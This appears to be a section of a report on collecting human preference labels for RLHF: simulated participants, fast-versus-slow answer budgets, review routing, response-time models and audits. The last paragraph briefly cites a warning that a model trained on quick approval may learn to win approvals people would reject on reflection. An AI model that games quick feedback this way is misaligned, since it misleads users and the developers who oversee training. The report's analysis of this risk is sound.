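The wording of the questions is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2018, fewer than 2,500 questions per task were too few for a language model to learn which ones people find hard, but today's models can read such questions and often answer them. A model would still have to predict how people respond, even if it knew the correct answers. In the table, predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence did worse than always saying 50%, because many people stayed unsure or were wrong. On political claims, knowing the truth and how people typically respond to it beat every algorithm, so a model that knew the facts would have had an advantage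 there.

### Language models in place of participants

Two studies from September 2026 had language models play people who deliberate. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used the records of America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas. They gave models the party, age, income and ten other attributes of real participants, then asked the poll's questions with and without its balanced briefing materials. One group of questions asked people to rate statements about supporters of the other party, such as that they aren't thinking clearly, from 0 to 10. The ratings changed like this:

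| Who answered | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile when the real ones became less so. For three other models, the change was in the right direction but five to seven times too large, and for one it was close to zero. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where the change was in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions. Another test replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The participants simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in the real people who deliberated. Much of the simulated change therefore can't have come from weighing the arguments.

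The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the real participants spent a weekend talking to each other and questioning experts, while the models only read. All five models have since been superseded. The simulations also started from each real participant's demographic attributes, but not their first answer, so the study doesn't test whether a fast answer helps predict a slow one.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with a model that started from the answer that person gave before the discussion. In the puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the 45 human groups in which every member had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time in the model's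 ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. A control run suggests that this happened because reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer separately. When they couldn't see each other's messages, 91% of groups were still unanimous. In ordinary mode, 31% of groups were unanimous when agents couldn't see the messages and 87% when they could. The main results come from one model and one puzzle, though agents running a second model also agreed too often.

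Neither study trained a model on pairs of fast and slow answers from the same people, as Evans and colleagues had in mind. But when Blair and colleagues gave a model a person's reflective dialogue, it predicted that person's later labels better, so information about the individual can help. For now, a developer who wants to know what people would think after deliberation can't rely on a model's predictions alone, but can use them if some real slow answers are available to correct them.

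### Correcting fast answers with a few slow ones

Suppose a developer has a budget of 2,100 units to estimate what share of people would approve an answer after careful thought. A fast answer costs 1 unit and a slow one costs 20, which includes recording the person's fast answer first.

The simplest plan is to buy 105 slow answers. If about half of people approve, each answer has a variance of 0.25, so the estimated approval rate has a variance of $0.25/105 = 0.0024$. Its typical error is the square root of that, or 4.9 percentage points.

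Buying 2,100 fast answers instead would reduce the typical error to about 1.1 points, but they would measure people's first reactions rather than their considered judgments. If 8% of people would move from approval to disapproval after thinking, and 2% would move the other way, the fast estimate of approval would be 6 points too high on average, however many people answered.

A mixed plan uses slow answers to measure that gap. The developer buys $n$ pairs, each with a fast answer $f$ and a slow answer $s$ from the same person, and $m$ separate fast answers. The estimate is

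$$\hat p = \text{mean of the } m \text{ separate fast answers} + \text{mean of } (s-f) \text{ in the } n \text{ pairs}$$

Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, so $s-f$ is zero unless the person changed her mind. If a share $c$ of people change, evenly in both directions, the variance of $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{0.25}{m} + \frac{c}{n}$$

These plans all cost 2,100 units:

| Plan | Variance if 10% change | Variance if 5% change |
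|---|---|---|
| 105 slow answers | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| 50 pairs and 1,100 fast answers | 0.0022 | 0.0012 |
| 70 pairs and 700 fast answers | 0.0018 | 0.0011 |

With 50 pairs, the mixed plan is only slightly more accurate than slow answers alone if 10% of people change their minds. If 5% do, its typical error is 3.5 points, and matching that with slow answers alone would take about 204 slow answers and nearly twice the budget. Buying more pairs and fewer separate fast answers improves the result in both cases.

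At these prices, even the best split between fast and slow answers does worse than slow answers alone once about 15% of people change their answers. If fast answers were free, the limit would be 25%. In the pilot that Evans describes, between 5% and 13% of answers moved across 50% from one time limit to the next. Those rates add up to about 30% over the whole session, though some people presumably changed back. A project should therefore collect a few dozen pairs of fast and slow answers before deciding how to spend the rest of its money. The pilot also gives some support for a mixed budget, since models trained on a mix of quick and slower answers predicted the ground truth better than models trained mostly on the quickest ones at the same total cost.

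A language model's predictions can replace the fast answers in the formula. The correction would remove even an average error as large as Gemini's. But the predictions save money only if they track differences between people or items, because otherwise $s-f$ varies as much as the slow answers.

### Deciding which items need slow review

The correction makes the average more accurate but doesn't identify which approvals would change under slow review. RLHF needs a label for each comparison, so a project also has to choose which comparisons get a slow answer, a step called routing. A simple rule sends a comparison to slow review when the annotator's confidence is low, several annotators disagree, or annotators take unusually long.

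There is some evidence that confidence helps show which fast answers will match slow ones. Evans and colleagues found that confident fast answers were less likely to change, while many answers that started at 50% moved towards 0% or 100%. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system also used a measure of confidence to decide which sentences to send to people. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* adds that a good predictor should detect questions unlike any it has handled before and refer them to a person.

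Disagreement between annotators can also show that a preference is weak. *ResponseRank* used the level of agreement among four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was. Its reward model scored 3.0 points higher than a standard reward model on a separate benchmark, and needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard model's score. Using annotators' own reports of whether their preference was clear or slight gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

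These signals show that a choice is uncertain, but uncertain choices aren't always worth reviewing. The two answers may be equally good, or the annotators may value different things. Slow answers are most useful where someone could find a large difference that quick readers missed.

### What response times reveal

Response time costs nothing to record, and psychologists have long known that people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this to learn preferences from fewer choices. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better-liked option at a rate $u$, the strength of the preference, with random noise along the way. The person chooses when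 it reaches $a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. If $c$ is the choice, written as 1 or −1, and $t$ is the decision time, then

$$P(c=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=\frac{u}{a}$$

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model again. The second means that consistent, quick choices indicate a strong preference. With $a = 1$, the model predicts:

| Strength of preference | Picks the preferred option | Average decision time |
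|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices alone can hardly distinguish a preference strength of 2 from a strength of 4, because people pick the preferred option 98% of the time at 2 and nearly 100% at 4, and it would take hundreds of repetitions to measure that difference with much precision. The decision time, however, halves. Li and colleagues accordingly found that response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, combining the two identified people's favourite option more reliably than using choices alone. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, and real annotators may not. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention wanders.

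Later work, mostly theoretical, extends the method to the conditions of AI training. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted it to neural reward models and made it less sensitive to errors in estimating response times. They tested it on half a million pairs of images, but simulated both the choices and the response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in its setting, choices alone can't always adapt a reward model to new people and that adding response times can. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a mixed group without knowing who gave which answer, and notes that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

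Response times didn't help in *ResponseRank*, the one test here on real text comparisons, even though it compared each annotator's times only with her own. A long answer takes longer to read however strongly the annotator feels about it, so a project using response times would at least have to adjust for length.

A deeper problem is that people can also answer quickly because they already lean one way. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) examines a drift-diffusion model in which people start at different points between the decision boundaries. In a large group, the fastest decisions reflect those starting points, while the slowest people decide as if they had started without a bias.

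For the lisinopril answers, this could make response times misleading. Suppose the merits favour the blunt answer B with a strength of 1, but the annotator likes tidy answers, so she starts 80% of the way from zero to A. With $a = 1$, she picks A about 66% of the time, and quickly. An estimate based only on her choices would show a preference for A with a strength of about 0.3. If the estimate also used her response times and assumed she started at zero, the strength would be 0.7. The true value on that scale is −1, so adding response times would increase the error from about 1.3 to 1.7.

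### Mistakes that nobody flags

Three annotators who glance at the lisinopril answers may all pick A quickly and confidently, and then none of the routing signals would trigger a review. A system that learned from past cases might become more certain about such items, because nobody corrected the annotators' choices.

When a rule selects which fast answers get slow review, a random sample of the unselected items should be reviewed too. Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons and its rule flags 2,000. Slow review would change 30% of the flagged answers and 5% of the rest. Reviewing every flagged item corrects 600 labels but leaves 400 wrong, 40% of the total errors. A developer who looked only at reviewed items would also conclude that careful thought changes 30% of fast answers, when the overall rate is 10%. The correction formula would fail for the same reason if its pairs of fast and slow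 answers came only from flagged items.

Slow review of the flagged items costs 40,000 units at the earlier prices. Auditing 200 random unflagged items would cost another 4,000. If 5% of the unflagged items were mislabeled, the audit would find about ten mistakes and estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. If the audit found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 120 wrong labels among all the unflagged items.

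An audit like this finds few of the 400 mistakes, but it may show what they have in common. If several of the ten it finds involve drug interactions, the project can send every medication question to review. The auditors need both time and sources to notice such mistakes.

One audit isn't enough if the labels are used for training. Evans warns that a system trained on signals that are quick to collect may score well on people's slow judgments at first and later diverge from them. As a model gets better at winning quick approval, more of its answers may be ones that people would reject on reflection. The audit and the correction therefore both have to use the model's newest answers.
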